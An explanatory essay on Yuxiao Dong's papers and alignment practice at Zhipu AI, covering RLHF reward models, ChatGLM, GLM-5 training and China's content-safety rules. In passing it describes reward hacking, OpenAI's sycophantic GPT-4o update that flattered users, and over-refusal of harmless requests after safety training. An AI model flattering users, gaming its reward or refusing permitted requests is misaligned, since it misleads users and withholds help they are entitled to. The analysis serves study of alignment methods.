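# What Yuxiao Dong's papers show about alignment practice at Zhipu AI and other Chinese labs

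## Yuxiao Dong, Zhipu AI and the meanings of alignment

Yuxiao Dong (东昱晓) is an associate professor of computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a senior co-author of the papers behind GLM, a family of large language models. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models and runs a public chatbot on them. The papers describe how Zhipu and its Tsinghua partners train a raw language model to behave as they want, which the field calls alignment. They bear on four questions about alignment at Chinese labs: whether labs prioritise helpfulness and capability over addressing severe risks, how candid the authors are about failures, how strongly the authors favour publishing finished models for anyone to download, and whether the safety commitments that Zhipu signed in Seoul in 2024 changed its practice.

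### From graphs to GLM

Dong studied networks before he worked on language models. He took his doctorate at the University of Notre Dame in 2017 and worked at Microsoft Research and Meta AI before joining Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group, according to his Tsinghua University staff page, *Yuxiao DONG*. His early work was on graph representation learning. A graph here is a set of items and the links between them, such as researchers and the papers they wrote. The method gives each item a list of numbers that ordinary machine-learning tools can use, and items with similar connections get similar numbers. Dong writes on his homepage that Facebook, Microsoft and Tencent used some of this work at large scale.

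The GLM line began around when Dong started supervising students at Tsinghua. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the team's own history, dates the first open model to 2021 and the much larger GLM-130B, an attempt to match OpenAI's GPT-3, to August 2022. After ChatGPT appeared, the team turned to alignment. On 14 March 2023 it put an aligned model online as the ChatGLM chatbot and released a small version, ChatGLM-6B, for download.

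Zhipu, the company behind the chatbot, grew out of the same university. *Z.ai/ Zhipu*, aiproem's interview with a Zhipu manager, traces it to THUDM, a Tsinghua data-mining lab. Eastmoney's *智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光，提出“摸高计划”* (2026), a report on a leaked staff letter, names Dong's senior colleague Jie Tang as its founder. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, Tsinghua researchers set up the company in 2019, and on 8 January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares in Hong Kong. Its market value was about $7 billion at the listing and about $65 billion by mid-July. The business is small and loses money. Li's report on its half-year results, *智谱业绩会* (2026), gives revenue of 954 million yuan and a loss of 2.07 billion.

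### Dong's role

Author lists are the best evidence of Dong's role in this work, though they need careful reading. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu et al., 2024) describes how the team trained its chatbot on human preferences. Dong is the last of eleven authors, a position computer scientists usually reserve for a senior supervisor, and he lists Tsinghua as his only affiliation. This does not indicate much distance from Zhipu, because Tang, the company's founder, also lists only Tsinghua. The first author, Zhenyu Hou, a doctoral student co-advised by Dong and Tang, lists both Tsinghua and Zhipu.

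The later reports come from far larger teams. The 2024 history lists names alphabetically, so Dong's position doesn't indicate his role. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites the 2025 report on GLM-4.5 with Dong second to last, just before Tang. *GLM-5* (2026), which covers a model built for long programming tasks, sorts more than 150 people by function and lists Dong second of six "Advisors", after Tang. Hou is one of its seven technical leads. Its core contributors include Mingdao Liu, another of Dong's doctoral students, and Yifan An, a former undergraduate of his who went to Zhipu in 2024.

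It is less clear whether he also holds a post at the company, and his homepage mentions none. Tech Buzz China's *DONG Yuxiao (董昱潇)* (2026), a third-party profile, lists Zhipu beside Tsinghua as a current organisation, but it gives no position at Zhipu and gets the characters of his name wrong. The description "academic adviser who trains some of the key engineers" fits all of this evidence. No public evidence shows that he decides what Zhipu tests for or releases.

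His homepage also sorts his recent language-model work under three headings, of which alignment is the smallest. "Agentic RL", which means training models by trial and error to carry out tasks with tools, has twelve entries, and pre-training has five. "Rlhf/alignment" has three, all concerned with what people like: two systems that score generated images or video by human taste, and a study of whether training on human feedback improves with more data and larger models.

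No known talk, interview or post by Dong, in English or Chinese, discusses severe risks from AI. He may still have discussed them in one of the more than two dozen invited talks on his homepage, most of which are listed only by venue. Two sets of his slides from 2023 give some indication of his concerns that year. *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM* (Dong, 2023) opens with a timeline of the team's releases and visitor figures for ChatGPT's website. *ChatGLM* (Dong, 2023) opens with the remark that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown Chinese research on large models to be a generation behind. According to its abstract, Tang's May 2024 talk at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, would cover the "opportunities, challenges, and risks of AGI", meaning AI with general human-level ability. Tang is the only speaker on the slides, *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI* (Tang, 2024), and his views can't be taken as Dong's.

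### Three meanings of alignment

In these papers, "alignment" mostly means getting a model to do what its users want. Zeng and colleagues call one version of GLM-4 "further aligned" because it can decide when to open a web browser or run a program. The abstract of *GLM-5* mentions advancing "model alignment and autonomy" and then describes a faster system for reinforcement learning. Someone who knows the word from debates about AI catastrophe could easily misread both passages, so it helps to separate three kinds of work.

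Preference alignment trains a model to give the answers people prefer. One example in Hou and colleagues is a request to plan a three-day trip to Beijing on a budget of under 5,000. The request raises no safety concern. The aim is for the model to produce more itineraries that keep to the budget and read well, and fewer that leave out the hotel.

Content safety means keeping text that is itself harmful, illegal or politically sensitive out of a model's answers. In China, it covers a request for a leaflet calling for the overthrow of the Communist Party, just as it would cover a request for a racist leaflet almost anywhere.

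Risk-focused safety deals with severe dangers: help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or a model that escapes its developers' control. For example, a user might ask a model to turn a known flaw in a web browser into a working attack, which is close to what CAISI asked of a GLM model in one of its tests. The answer may be blandly worded, but the danger depends on whether the model can do the task and whether anything stops it. A developer therefore has to measure what the model can do as well as the tone of its answers.

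The categories overlap, since instructions for making a pathogen are both illegal content and a severe risk. Refusing to give them would address both concerns. But the two need different tests, because a model can pass every check on offensive text without its makers knowing how much it would help a competent attacker.

Hou and colleagues describe content safety when they define "safety" for their annotators, who look for harmful or toxic material and for "content that could potentially provoke controversy". They do not mention severe risks in the definition.

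### What Chinese rules ask of a chatbot

That definition makes more sense when read alongside Chinese law. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The measures have been in force since that August and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion of state power, damages national unity, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. The same article bans obscene material and harmful falsehoods, and it requires steps against discrimination. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report the matter. Providers of any service that can sway public opinion or mobilise people must also go through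 a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator.

The Measures exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the mainland public. They therefore apply much more directly to the ChatGLM chatbot than to a research paper or a GLM model that a foreign company downloads and runs for customers abroad.

A technical standard sets numerical thresholds for these duties. China's cybersecurity standards committee published the first version, TC260-003, in early 2024. It lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccuracy or unreliability in services with special safety needs, such as medical ones. The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. It must also keep at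 least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about Chinese politics, history and religion, so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing every question on those subjects. A national standard based on this document, GB/T 45654-2025, came into force on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but a company that wants its filing accepted has a strong reason to follow it.

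Under a general clause in the 2024 document, providers should also watch for severe risks, including AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and the use of models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The clause has no question bank or pass mark, so this document gives Chinese companies a numerical target for content safety but only a general instruction on severe risks. Hou and colleagues' concern with controversy fits a product that has to pass a content safety test, but plenty of Western companies also want a bland chatbot, and the wording alone does not prove that the rules caused it.

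Chinese discussion of severe risks has taken place elsewhere. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) treats the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association as a pivotal moment for the country's governance of the most advanced models.

### How the training works

A language model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text from trillions of examples. The resulting model can continue a document but may not answer a question. Given a request to plan a trip to Beijing, it might write three more requests for trips.

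In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the next step, people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to reproduce them. Zeng and colleagues report that the developers wrote most of these examples themselves for the first ChatGLM models. SFT quickly teaches a model the form of an answer, but expert examples are expensive, and many requests have no single right answer to copy.

Judging is easier than writing, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of that. Annotators see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Their choices train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score. The usual formula says that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

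σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If one itinerary scores 2 and the other 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the annotators' choices as well as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score of 2 means little by itself.

Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores only approximate what people want, and a model that chases them too hard may find answers that score well and serve nobody, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's answers become less like those of the SFT version it started from:

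reward = score − β × (drift from the SFT model)

A smaller β lets the model move further from its original behavior, which gives it more room to improve but also to exploit flaws in the reward. The best-known algorithm of this type is PPO, which trains the model on answers it writes during training. DPO, a simpler alternative, uses a fixed collection of better and worse answers. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the learned judge with a verifiable reward, such as whether the final number is right or the program passes its tests.

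The same training process can serve any of the three kinds of alignment. If annotators give low ratings to answers that help a would-be attacker, the model learns to refuse, but the reward model learns little about such requests if annotators never see them. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on which requests were included and what annotators were told to look for.

### What papers can show

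A company may leave safety work out of its technical reports because it is dull, because it would help people trying to get around it, or because a competitor might copy it. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without publishing any results on its safeguards, according to CAISI, yet the model refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. Deliberate safety tuning is the obvious explanation for those refusals, and Hou names "alignment and safety tuning" among his current interests. But a model can also learn to refuse from other models' answers in its training data, and the reports don't show which happened here.

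Zeng and colleagues name "safety alignment" as one step in the training of GLM-4, but readers cannot tell from the phrase alone how long the step took or which dangers it covered.

No one can infer one person's opinions from a team report. *GLM-5* lists Dong as an adviser, which shows only that he advised the project. He may have argued for more work on severe risks and lost, or he may never have raised the subject. The papers are much stronger evidence about method, because once a team has published its annotator instructions and reward formula, outsiders can compare them with those of OpenAI or Meta.

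## Training ChatGLM on human preferences

In April 2024 Hou and colleagues published the annotator instructions and the reward formula behind the public ChatGLM chatbot. They worked with two models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, with 6 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The paper describes the method and several of its failures in detail but doesn't measure safety.

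### From requests to a reward model

The team began by choosing requests for the chatbot to answer. It based them on real uses, sorted them by intention so that every kind of task had enough examples, and used a classifier to remove the poor ones. A request needed a clear purpose and a clear meaning, and a model had to be able to answer it. These criteria ruled out "Christmas, Reindeer, Christmas Tree", which had no clear meaning, and a request for tomorrow's winning lottery number, which no model could know. Hou and colleagues do not describe collecting any requests designed to draw out harmful answers.

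Annotators then compared 221,866 pairs of answers from various chat models. For each pair they picked the better answer, weighing helpfulness and safety together. Helpfulness included fluency, so drifting from Chinese into English counted against an answer. Safety included avoiding controversy. The team discarded ties and circular judgments, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

When an annotator prefers one answer to another, the choice doesn't record why. For example, an annotator might prefer a short, bland answer about a disputed political event to a long, frank one because it seemed safer, or just because it was clearer, and the reward model can't distinguish between these reasons. Zeng and colleagues later wrote that ChatGLM's annotators scored answers on several dimensions, including safety, so the team may have had separate safety scores, but the reward model was trained only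 on the overall choice.

It learned by minimising this quantity over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is about 1.31, so training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

People tend to like long, well-structured answers, so a reward model trained on their choices can end up scoring answers by length instead of content. To counter this, the ChatGLM team grouped pairs of answers into buckets by their difference in length, then balanced each bucket so that the longer answer won as often as it lost. For example, if the longer answer had won 700 of 1,000 comparisons in a bucket, dropping 400 of those wins would leave 300 on each side, and length would no longer predict the winner in that bucket.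 Narrower buckets remove more of the bias.

The scores also swung widely during training because the loss depended only on the difference between two scores, which left their actual values unconstrained. The team added the square of each score to the loss to pull the scores towards zero.

### Training against a reference answer

Before reinforcement learning, the team filtered its requests again. The chatbot wrote several answers to each request, and the team dropped any request whose answers all got similar scores from the reward model, because the chatbot had little to learn from it.

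The first of the team's two training methods was PPO with the usual KL penalty. The difficulty was that the reward model gave very different scores to different kinds of task, so a high score might reflect an easy task more than a good answer. The team therefore generated one reference answer to each request in advance and subtracted its score:

reward = (score of new answer − score of reference answer) − β × (drift from the SFT model)

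Suppose the chatbot writes a poem that scores 3.2, where the reference poem scored 3.0, and solves a maths problem with a score of 0.5, where the reference solution scored −1.0. On raw scores, the poem earns over six times as much as the solution, although it barely improves on its reference. Subtracting the reference scores leaves 0.2 for the poem and 1.5 for the solution. If the KL penalty takes another 0.1 from each, the final rewards are 0.1 and 1.4. The subtraction puts different requests on a common scale without changing which of two answers to the same request scores higher. It also starts training with rewards near zero, which Hou and colleagues found made training more stable.

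DPO, the second method, takes each fixed pair of a better and a worse answer and minimises

loss = −log σ(β × (gain for better answer − gain for worse answer))

where "gain" is the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become than it was under the SFT model. The original version of DPO uses human choices directly and has no reward model. The ChatGLM team kept its reward model and used it to pick pairs with clearly different scores, so it could make new training pairs without more annotation.

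DPO was also much easier to run than PPO. Training the 32B model with PPO took two to three days on at least 8 or 16 servers, each with eight A100 chips, and generating answers generally took up more than 80% of the training time.

### Abilities lost in training

After SFT, the chatbot called itself ChatGLM when a user asked who it was, but after reinforcement learning it called itself "an AI assistant". It also began producing invalid JSON, a structured text format that other software reads. Businesses that feed the chatbot's output into their own programs would quickly notice these errors. Hou and colleagues suggest that the problems arose because the new training data differed from the SFT data and the reward model failed to capture such fine details. The KL penalty had not prevented them, perhaps because one misplaced bracket adds very little to a model's overall drift.

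To reduce these failures, Hou and colleagues also trained the chatbot at each step to predict, word by word, a small set of human-written answers to particular tasks. This next-token loss gives a direct signal about exact wording, which one score for a whole answer can't provide. They recommend the technique but don't report how often the failures occurred or how much the technique reduced them. They also don't test the length balancing separately.

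They also write that the problem "gets little attention in previous studies", which is hard to reconcile with a paper they cite. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT and reported the same kind of loss, which they called an "alignment tax". PPO had made the model worse at several tests of reading comprehension and at translating French. Mixing in more training on the original pre-training text removed most of the loss. A larger KL penalty worked less well because it greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored two of the reading scores. Zhipu applies the same idea, but uses human-written answers to chosen tasks instead of raw text.

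Meta reported a similar problem in *Llama 2* (2023), where the third round of preference training left the model worse at writing rhyming lines. Including the best answers from earlier rounds in training fixed this, though Meta gave no figures for the improvement either.

### What improved

Annotators compared the 32B model before and after PPO on 400 Chinese requests, 50 for each of eight kinds of task. They preferred the PPO version in 30% of the comparisons and the earlier version in 15%, and the other 55% were ties.

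| Task | PPO won | Tied | SFT won | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 40% | 52% | 8% | 32 |
| Role-play | 42% | 42% | 16% | 26 |
| Knowledge | 36% | 50% | 14% | 22 |
| Programming | 22% | 72% | 6% | 16 |
| Semantic extraction | 30% | 50% | 20% | 10 |
| Multilingual | 32% | 44% | 24% | 8 |
| Logic | 20% | 64% | 16% | 4 |
| Maths | 16% | 70% | 14% | 2 |

The overall lead, about 120 wins to 60, is too large to be luck, but the lead in maths is only one request out of 50. Programming results were better than the team expected, but those requests mostly asked for practical guidance, such as how to install software, and the team says its reward model still struggles to spot errors in code. Training on human preferences seems to work well for teaching style but poorly for teaching reasoning, which helps explain why Zhipu's later work turned to rewards that a program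 can check.

The other test was AlignBench, a set of 683 Chinese questions that GPT-4 marks from 1 to 10. The 32B model scored 6.37 after SFT, 6.68 with DPO and 6.75 with PPO. Hou and colleagues say the gains were larger in writing, open questions and role-play than in maths and logic, but their table only partly supports this. Under PPO, the logic score rose by 0.60 and the writing score by 0.47, while the scores for maths and professional knowledge fell slightly. The test comes from the same group, and *AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023) lists Dong and Tang as the corresponding authors. The paper reports that GPT-4's marks ranked models almost exactly as people did, but agreed less closely with people's marks on single answers, with a correlation of about 0.64.

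The reward model agreed with people on about 65% of test pairs for the 32B model and 59% for the 6B one, where guessing would get 50%. These results are less poor than they sound because people often disagree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI's annotators agreed about 73% of the time, and that its reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose data they were not trained on about 70% of the time. The ChatGLM paper gives no agreement rate for its own annotators, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 35% the reward model could have got right.

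Hou and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may explain part of the AlignBench gain, because GPT-4 tends to favour length. But their discussion of length contains mistakes. They write that every trained model gave longer answers than its SFT version, but in their table the 6B model's average answer fell from 255 tokens (word fragments) to 237 under PPO. For the 32B model, they report increases of 32.6% with DPO and 22.9% with PPO, but the token counts in the same table give 34.5% and 24.2%.

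Both mistakes look like editing slips, since neither makes the results look better. The text also doesn't discuss the paper's best evidence that PPO did more than make answers longer, which is that the 6B model's AlignBench score rose from 4.58 to 4.90 while its answers got shorter.

According to another sentence, which matters more to anyone copying the method, PPO *without* the reference answer drifted much less from the SFT model, "as expected". If true, this would be a reason to drop the reference answer, which the team recommends for keeping training stable. Most likely, someone wrote "without" instead of "with", but this is worth checking before relying on either version.

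### The missing safety results

Hou and colleagues say that their training made ChatGLM's answers safer, but none of their results tables contains a safety score. Neither the human evaluation nor AlignBench has a safety category, and AlignBench's questions were screened to make sure they were "safe and insensitive". A model could therefore become more willing to write a phishing email without scoring lower on either test.

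*SafetyBench* (2023), a set of multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, was already available and could have provided a simple check before and after PPO. It includes a score of about 76% for a ChatGLM2 model, against 89% for GPT-4. In June 2024 Zeng and colleagues reported a score of 87.2% for GLM-4, almost level with the 87.5% of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. They also described a red team, a group that tries to provoke unsafe answers, and annotators who rewrote those answers for further training. But they gave no score from before the preference training, so its effect remains unknown. The test also measures whether a model recognises the safe option, not whether it refuses a harmful request, and none of its seven categories is specifically about severe risks such as weapons or cyberattacks.

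In its published work on alignment, this team measured whether people liked the answers. Zhipu may well have had unpublished results of other kinds, for instance from the security assessment that Chinese rules require.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI also told their annotators to favour helpfulness during training, but to favour truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They reported that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, showed no improvement on bias, and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when prompted to be toxic. They described its tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation. The two teams therefore differed more in what they measured than in what they rewarded.

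### Separating helpfulness from safety

By April 2024, two published methods scored safety separately. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, over six times as many as Zhipu, and trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. *Llama 2* explains that the two goals sometimes conflict, which makes it hard to judge both with a single model. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb are helpful to the person who asked for them but unsafe. During PPO, the reward was the safety score if the request had a safety tag or the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score.

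Because its safety data was separate, Meta could also vary the amount of safety training. As Meta increased the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000, the model handled dangerous requests much better and its average helpfulness score stayed level, but it also refused more harmless requests that sounded alarming, such as one for a recipe called "Christmas Crack". Zhipu could not have run the same experiment on its overall preferences, because they contain no separate safety data to add or remove.

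The other method came from Peking University, a few minutes from Tsinghua. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and trained a model on each ranking. The reward then took the form

reward = helpfulness score − λ × harm score

where λ rises when the average harm score goes over a set limit and falls when it is under. Training therefore pushes hard on safety only while the model is failing at it.

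They also tried training on a single overall preference, as Zhipu later did. Annotators agreed 61.7% of the time on the overall choice, compared with 69.0% when judging only helpfulness and 66.5% when judging only safety. Training on the overall choice made answers clearly more helpful but reduced harm far less than training on the separate scores did. Over three rounds of the full method, the share of harmful answers on their test fell from 53.1% to 2.5%.

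That drop overstates what Zhipu would have gained. Dai and colleagues started from a small model that gave harmful answers about half the time, and from the second round on they added new hostile requests to the training, so the separate scores don't explain the whole drop. The limit also applies to average harm, so some answers can still be harmful. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), the method offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to stay within the limit.

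Hou and colleagues knew that researchers in Beijing had already used separate safety scores, because they cite the Peking University paper. They don't say why they did not adopt the method. Asking one question per pair costs less than asking two, and a company improving a general chatbot may have cared most about ordinary requests.

### How unusual is the candour?

To its credit, the ChatGLM paper reports that training made the product worse in ways its users would see. OpenAI and Meta had reported similar problems in 2022 and 2023, so such disclosure was normal for a good technical report of the time.

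A harder comparison is OpenAI's account of a failure that reached the public. On 25 April 2025 the company finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" and compared the follow-up to a good postmortem of a service outage.

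OpenAI's follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, but its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

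OpenAI's admission is more uncomfortable than Zhipu's about a broken JSON file, because it concerns a decision by people who had a warning. OpenAI also had less choice about admitting the problem, since millions of users had already seen it, whereas Zhipu's team volunteered faults that outsiders might never have traced to its training. The ChatGLM paper is more open about method. It gives the reward formula and the number of comparisons, while OpenAI does not disclose how much weight the clicks carried or how sycophantic the model became. Hou and colleagues do not say who decided that a version of ChatGLM was ready for the public, or whether anyone objected.

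## Reinforcement learning for reasoning and agents

Preference training had barely changed ChatGLM's maths performance. One possible remedy was to scale it up, since more data and larger models had worked so well in pre-training. Dong's group tested this idea in a paper published in December 2024.

### The limits of a learned judge

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models for *Does RLHF Scale?*. They varied the size of the chatbot and the reward model (from 9 to 200 billion parameters), the number of training prompts, the number of answers generated per prompt, and the algorithm.

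Most of these changes helped a little at first, then stopped helping. After SFT, the 9B chatbot averaged 50.7 on five tests of maths, science, programming and general knowledge. The best settings in the team's comparison of algorithms raised that to 53.9. With PPO, going from 4 to 16 answers per request added 0.7 points with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and 0.1 with a 32-billion-parameter one. When the team trained on more than 200,000 requests, the chatbot's scores from the reward model kept rising, but its test results soon flattened.

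Larger chatbots also gained less. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the chatbot grew from 9B to 200B. This may be partly because larger models start with higher scores and have less room to improve. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model caused the fall. Their AlignBench results fit that explanation, since the larger reward model did worse there than the smaller one, perhaps because it had learned the noise in the annotators' choices. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly reports that adding more new training requests made the results noticeably worse.

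If the judge is the problem, tasks with known answers look attractive, because a program can check the final answer against the correct one regardless of how convincing the working looks. *Does RLHF Scale?* didn't test this directly, because it used a learned reward model even for maths.

The finding also matters for safety, because safety tasks rarely have checkable answers. No simple program can decide, for example, whether a reply about pathogens reveals too much. A lab that shifts its effort to tasks with checkable answers will therefore tend to put less into safety, even if no one intends that.

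### T1: rewarding the right answer

In the group's next paper, *T1*, Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained three open models to reason at length about maths, rewarding only correctness. One model came from Zhipu and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Dong is the last author and one of two corresponding authors.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning on about 12,000 problems. Several language models attempted each problem, and another model explained what was wrong with the failed attempts and checked the successful ones. A model then merged the attempts and comments into one long solution, including the mistakes. Most earlier training data showed only correct steps, so a model trained on it saw few examples of noticing an error and recovering.

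For reinforcement learning, the team kept about 30,000 problems that were hard but not hopeless. A model had to solve each of them at least once in 16 tries, but in fewer than 30% of the tries. During training, the model wrote 64 answers to every problem, where earlier work had mostly used eight or fewer. A correct answer earned 1 and an incorrect one 0. The team then compared each answer with the others:

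adjusted reward = reward − average reward of the other 63 answers

Suppose 8 of the 64 answers are right. Each right answer gets 1 − 7/63, or about 0.89, and each wrong one gets 0 − 8/63, or about −0.13. On a hard problem, each of the few right answers therefore affects the model much more than each of the many wrong ones.

This only works if the 64 answers differ. A model that has found one decent approach tends to repeat it, so the team used several methods to keep it exploring:

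- It sampled at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely. For the 14B model, a temperature of 1.2 gave 29.3% on AIME, a US mathematics competition, against 19.1% at 0.9. Training at 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps.
- It added a small bonus for keeping several next words plausible.
- It loosened the KL penalty. The penalty counted only how much further an answer had drifted than the other answers to the same problem, and the version from which the team measured drift moved slowly along with the model.

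This freedom can produce nonsense, so an answer scored −1 if it repeated itself, ran too long, mixed languages or contained garbled text, even if its final result was right. By step 120, 1.6% of the 14B model's answers were over the length limit with this penalty, compared with 16.3% without it. The model's accuracy on a standard maths test was 81.2% with the penalty and 76.4% without it.

The gains on the 2024 AIME problems were large:

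| Starting model | Original chat version | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1.7% | 4.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.7% | 10.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 24.9% | 50.6% |

The best result matched the 50.0% scored by QwQ-32B-preview, Qwen's own reasoning model. AIME has only 30 problems, but the team averaged scores over 32 runs, and the gains from reinforcement learning are far too large to be noise. The 14B model also gained six points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, although almost none of its training problems were about science. These scores are low by 2026 standards, but the method is close to the one Zhipu later used in its products.

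Hou and colleagues say that a right-or-wrong reward works well for reasoning and is less prone to reward hacking than a trained reward model. They tested T1 only on maths and science. They write in their impact statement that the work may have many consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". That sentence comes from the conference's template, and many papers use it unchanged, so it is weak evidence of what the team thought.

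### GLM-4.5 and GLM-5

Zhipu used the same approach to train its much larger 2025 flagship model. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes separate training for reasoning, for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) and for general chat. The reasoning stage used problems with checkable answers and dropped the KL penalty. Zhipu rewarded a web-search agent for a correct final answer and a coding agent for passing a project's tests. If an agent wrote a tool command in the wrong format, the attempt ended with a reward of zero.

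In the general stage, annotators compared answers on safety, instruction following, factual correctness and other qualities, then gave an overall preference. As with ChatGLM, which had used the same design a year earlier, the label doesn't record whether safety decided the choice. The team based part of this stage on about 5,000 requests in 139 narrow categories. A further stage, "Pathology RL", targeted mixed languages, repetition and formatting mistakes rather than dangerous behaviour.

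*GLM-4.5* also has a section on safety tests. It gives scores on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test that the team had already used for GLM-4 in 2024, for models from several labs:

| Model | Average | Illegal activities | Offensiveness | Unfairness and bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 89.9 | 91.0 | 83.0 | 77.4 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 90.5 | 93.3 | 90.3 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.8 | 90.7 | 84.7 | 72.3 |
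| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.5 | 81.7 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 89.7 | 94.3 | 85.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 90.5 | 91.7 | 84.3 | 78.0 |

Apart from DeepSeek-R1, there is no gap between Chinese and Western labs on this test. The GLM team says bias is the area that needs work because it is GLM-4.5's lowest score. Compared with its rivals, though, the model does well on bias and is weaker on offensiveness, where it trails Kimi K2 by seven points. Like GLM-4's score in 2024, these results don't measure severe risks.

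*GLM-5*, from February 2026, describes three stages of reinforcement learning, first for reasoning, then for agents, then for general behaviour. The reasoning stage again used right-or-wrong rewards and omitted the KL penalty, this time "to accelerate RL improvement". For the agent stage, the team turned real software problems into more than 10,000 practice environments in which tests could check the model's work. The model's download page describes the purpose of reinforcement learning as bridging the gap "between competence and excellence".

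The general stage had three aims: correctness, "emotional intelligence" and quality on particular tasks such as translation and role-play. Safety is not one of them, although it was on the annotators' list in the previous report. It is also not one of the three categories of SFT data, which are general chat, reasoning, and coding and agents. Some safety examples may well be in the general chat data, but someone copying GLM-5's training from these descriptions wouldn't know to include any.

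The KL penalty also helps to preserve any refusals a model has learned, so dropping it may weaken them. Zhipu replaces the penalty with a final stage in which the model learns from its own earlier versions to recover abilities it lost during training. This stage could restore refusals too, but Zhipu describes it as a way to recover skills.

### Learning from one attempt at a time

Training for T1 and the two GLM models relied on comparing several attempts at the same problem, a method whose best-known form is GRPO. This created a practical difficulty with long tasks. If one attempt at a software task takes five minutes and another takes three hours, training can't use the short one until the long one finishes, and by then the model has changed.

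*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAO, a method that trains on each attempt as soon as it finishes instead of using a group of attempts. A second model, called the critic, estimates how well an attempt is likely to go, and training uses the difference between that estimate and the result. Roughly, if the critic estimates a 70% chance of success, a success counts as +0.3 and a failure as −0.7.

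An inaccurate critic would misdirect training, so the team updated the critic twice for every update of the main model and froze the part of the critic that had made its training unstable. They also ignored any token whose probability had changed too much since the model generated it. In the maths runs, the limits were 0.7 and 6 times the token's original probability.

Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, while SAO ran for about 1,000. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the starting model solved 23.0%, GRPO with the same token filter solved 27.0%, and SAO solved 29.8%, about 14 more problems than the filtered GRPO. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a reproduction without Zhipu's pre-trained critic, which is not public. This version beat GRPO on agent tasks but did worse on reasoning, so part of SAO's advantage seems to depend on that critic.

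Dong is much more closely connected to this paper than to the GLM reports. It has four authors, with Dong listed last, and the two first authors did the work as interns at Zhipu. The company then used SAO to train GLM-5.2.

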